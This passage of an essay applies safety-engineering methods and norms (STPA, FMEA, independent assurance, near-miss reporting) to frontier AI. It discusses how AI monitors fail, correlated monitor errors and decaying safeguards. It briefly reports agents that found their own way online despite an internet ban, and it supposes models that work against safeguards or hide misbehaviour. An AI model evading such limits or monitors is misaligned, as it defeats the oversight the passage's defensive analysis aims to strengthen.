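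OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which staff let a test continue after an alarm, happened weeks after the analysis appeared and followed a similar pattern. The resemblance is only weak evidence for the method, because late or missing information contributes to many accidents.

Carlucci and colleagues refused to rank which of their hazards matter most, because they had no data on how often alarms arrive late or reviewers miss a problem. A company could get that data from its own records, but it would have more trouble explaining why the agent itself might do something harmful. An engineer can trace an autopilot's unwanted command to a line of code or a faulty sensor, but nobody can reliably do this for a large AI model.

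An agent that worked against its safeguards would cause more trouble still. Carlucci and colleagues also used a method for studying how ordinary variation in people's work adds up to an accident, but it assumes that nobody is deliberately evading the controls. Under that assumption, it produced a plausible account of how safeguards could decay. In that account, staff grant exceptions, delete alarm rules that have never caught anything, and review more and more code with the same number of people. Each decision seems reasonable, much as NASA's decisions about the O-rings did, but every safeguard weakens at once.

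### Four norms

Engineers can write exact rules for an agent with a narrow job. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user adds an appointment at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, and the agent moves a work meeting and tells colleagues why. Software outside the agent could prevent this by blocking any email that contains details its recipient shouldn't see. In a simplified mathematical model, the researchers found leaks only when such rules were absent. The result depends on someone correctly labelling what is private, and the researchers concede that rules are much harder to write for agents with a wide range of tasks.

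Developers can still specify some of the conditions around a more general system. In a reply to Byrnes, Troynikov suggests limiting physical resources such as computing power and electricity, which engineers know how to measure. A ban on internet access during dangerous tests is a similar limit, and Anthropic's testing partner could have checked the connection without understanding the model. But OpenAI's agents found their own way online, so a limit like this protects people only while the system can't get around it.

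Aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours does not transfer directly to frontier AI, because many copies of a model can run at once. If a million copies ran at once and each failed catastrophically once in a billion hours, a catastrophe would occur every 1,000 hours on average, or about every six weeks. Developers would need to set a limit on the combined failure rate of all copies.

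They would also struggle to show that they had met it. Carlucci and colleagues point out that no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, and that nobody has an accepted way to break such an event into steps and estimate the chance of each. They feared that estimates based on public information would look more reliable than they were. Kroll and colleagues also prefer methods that do not depend on probabilities. On this point, some safety engineers agree with the AI companies rather than with critics who want numerical estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

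Companies can measure the failure rates of individual safeguards. If staff secretly plant 3,000 examples of forbidden behaviour and a monitor catches them all, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 examples of that kind. Such a test would expose a monitor that is much worse than the company believes, but it does not give the chance of a catastrophe.

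The norm of **independent assurance** transfers well where auditors only have to check whether a company followed its own procedures. Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish summary figures, such as how long staff take to respond to an alarm, and give an auditor the full data in confidence. That would address the reasonable worry that publishing details of the safeguards might help someone evade them.

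Independence is harder to get when AI checks AI. Suppose one monitor misses 1 in 100 harmful actions. Adding a second monitor that fails independently would reduce the misses to 1 in 10,000, but adding a copy of the first would leave them at 1 in 100, because it would miss the same actions. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot assume systems fail independently, even when different teams developed them. Human reviewers can lose their independence too. If they read an agent's explanation before its code, they may check whether the code fits the explanation and miss what else the code does.

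Near-miss reporting is the safety norm that AI companies can adopt with the least change, since staff can record that an agent got online without knowing why it did. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), written by an engineer from the oil and chemical industries, lists near-miss investigation among the core activities of reliability engineering. The lessons may not last as long in AI as in aviation, because a company can replace its model overnight while its alarms are still set for the old one. Reports also will not reveal misbehaviour that a model hides.

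### Using these methods in a hurry

Busy people may not use a method even if it works. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies between June and August 2022. The researchers spent about five minutes each explaining STPA and an older method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), and asked how each might apply to the participants' work.

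In FMEA, engineers list the ways each part could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, its likelihood and how hard it would be to detect, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. One participant said nobody knew whether some risks were "10% likely, 90% likely". If a failure scores 10 for severity and 5 for difficulty of detection, the result is 50 with a likelihood score of 1 and 450 with a score of 9, so the method gives little help in setting priorities when the likelihood is that uncertain.

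Participants liked that both methods were more systematic than their own practice, but were less hopeful about using them. Product teams were rewarded for launches, it was often unclear who was responsible for a risk, and people found it hard even to describe the whole system in writing. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Several participants asked how either method could handle a model with no defined use, a milder form of Byrnes's objection.

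These were first impressions from people with no training in safety engineering, and most of the companies were large multinationals. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT made general-purpose models a mass product. But most of the obstacles participants described came from how companies reward and organise their staff, and a better method would not remove them.

The newer trials resolve some of the doubts. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a coding agent with little change to the method, and Doshi and colleagues turned its results into rules that a computer can enforce. AI may also reduce the labour. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA. Its developers then applied the tool to itself and derived 29 principles for governing it, which was a sensible precaution but does not replace analysis by an outsider. None of these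 trials took place inside a frontier AI company with access to its records, and none tested whether the analysis prevents accidents.

### Technical and organisational norms

Byrnes's argument is strongest against technical norms, such as writing a complete specification or predicting a system's behaviour from its parts. AI developers may have to replace these with new ones. His argument gives no reason to drop organisational norms, such as deciding who can stop a project, protecting people who report bad news and letting outsiders check the work. These matter more when engineers understand a machine poorly, because the company is more likely to be wrong.

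AI companies could fill some of the organisational gaps quickly. Carlucci and colleagues read the published frameworks and related documents and found a named authority that could expand a model's use inside the company before an audit, but no named authority that could reduce it. Someone may well have that power in practice, and if so, the company could name them without solving any problem in AI research.

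Kroll and colleagues dispute the division between technical and organisational norms. They argue that safety is a property of the whole system of people, machines and incentives, so a technical test is useful only if somebody has to act when a model fails it. They are also sceptical of companies that treat culture as a component they can add. Experiments have found, for example, that appointing a devil's advocate does little good if colleagues know the dissent isn't sincere.

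They are right about how accidents happen. In the coding-agent example, the damage depends on both the monitor's delay and the time staff take to approve a shutdown, and a company that assigned these to separate departments might fix neither. But the distinction is useful for judging a company's excuses. A developer can truthfully say that nobody knows how to specify a very general AI, but that doesn't excuse ignoring an alarm or failing to decide who may shut the system down.
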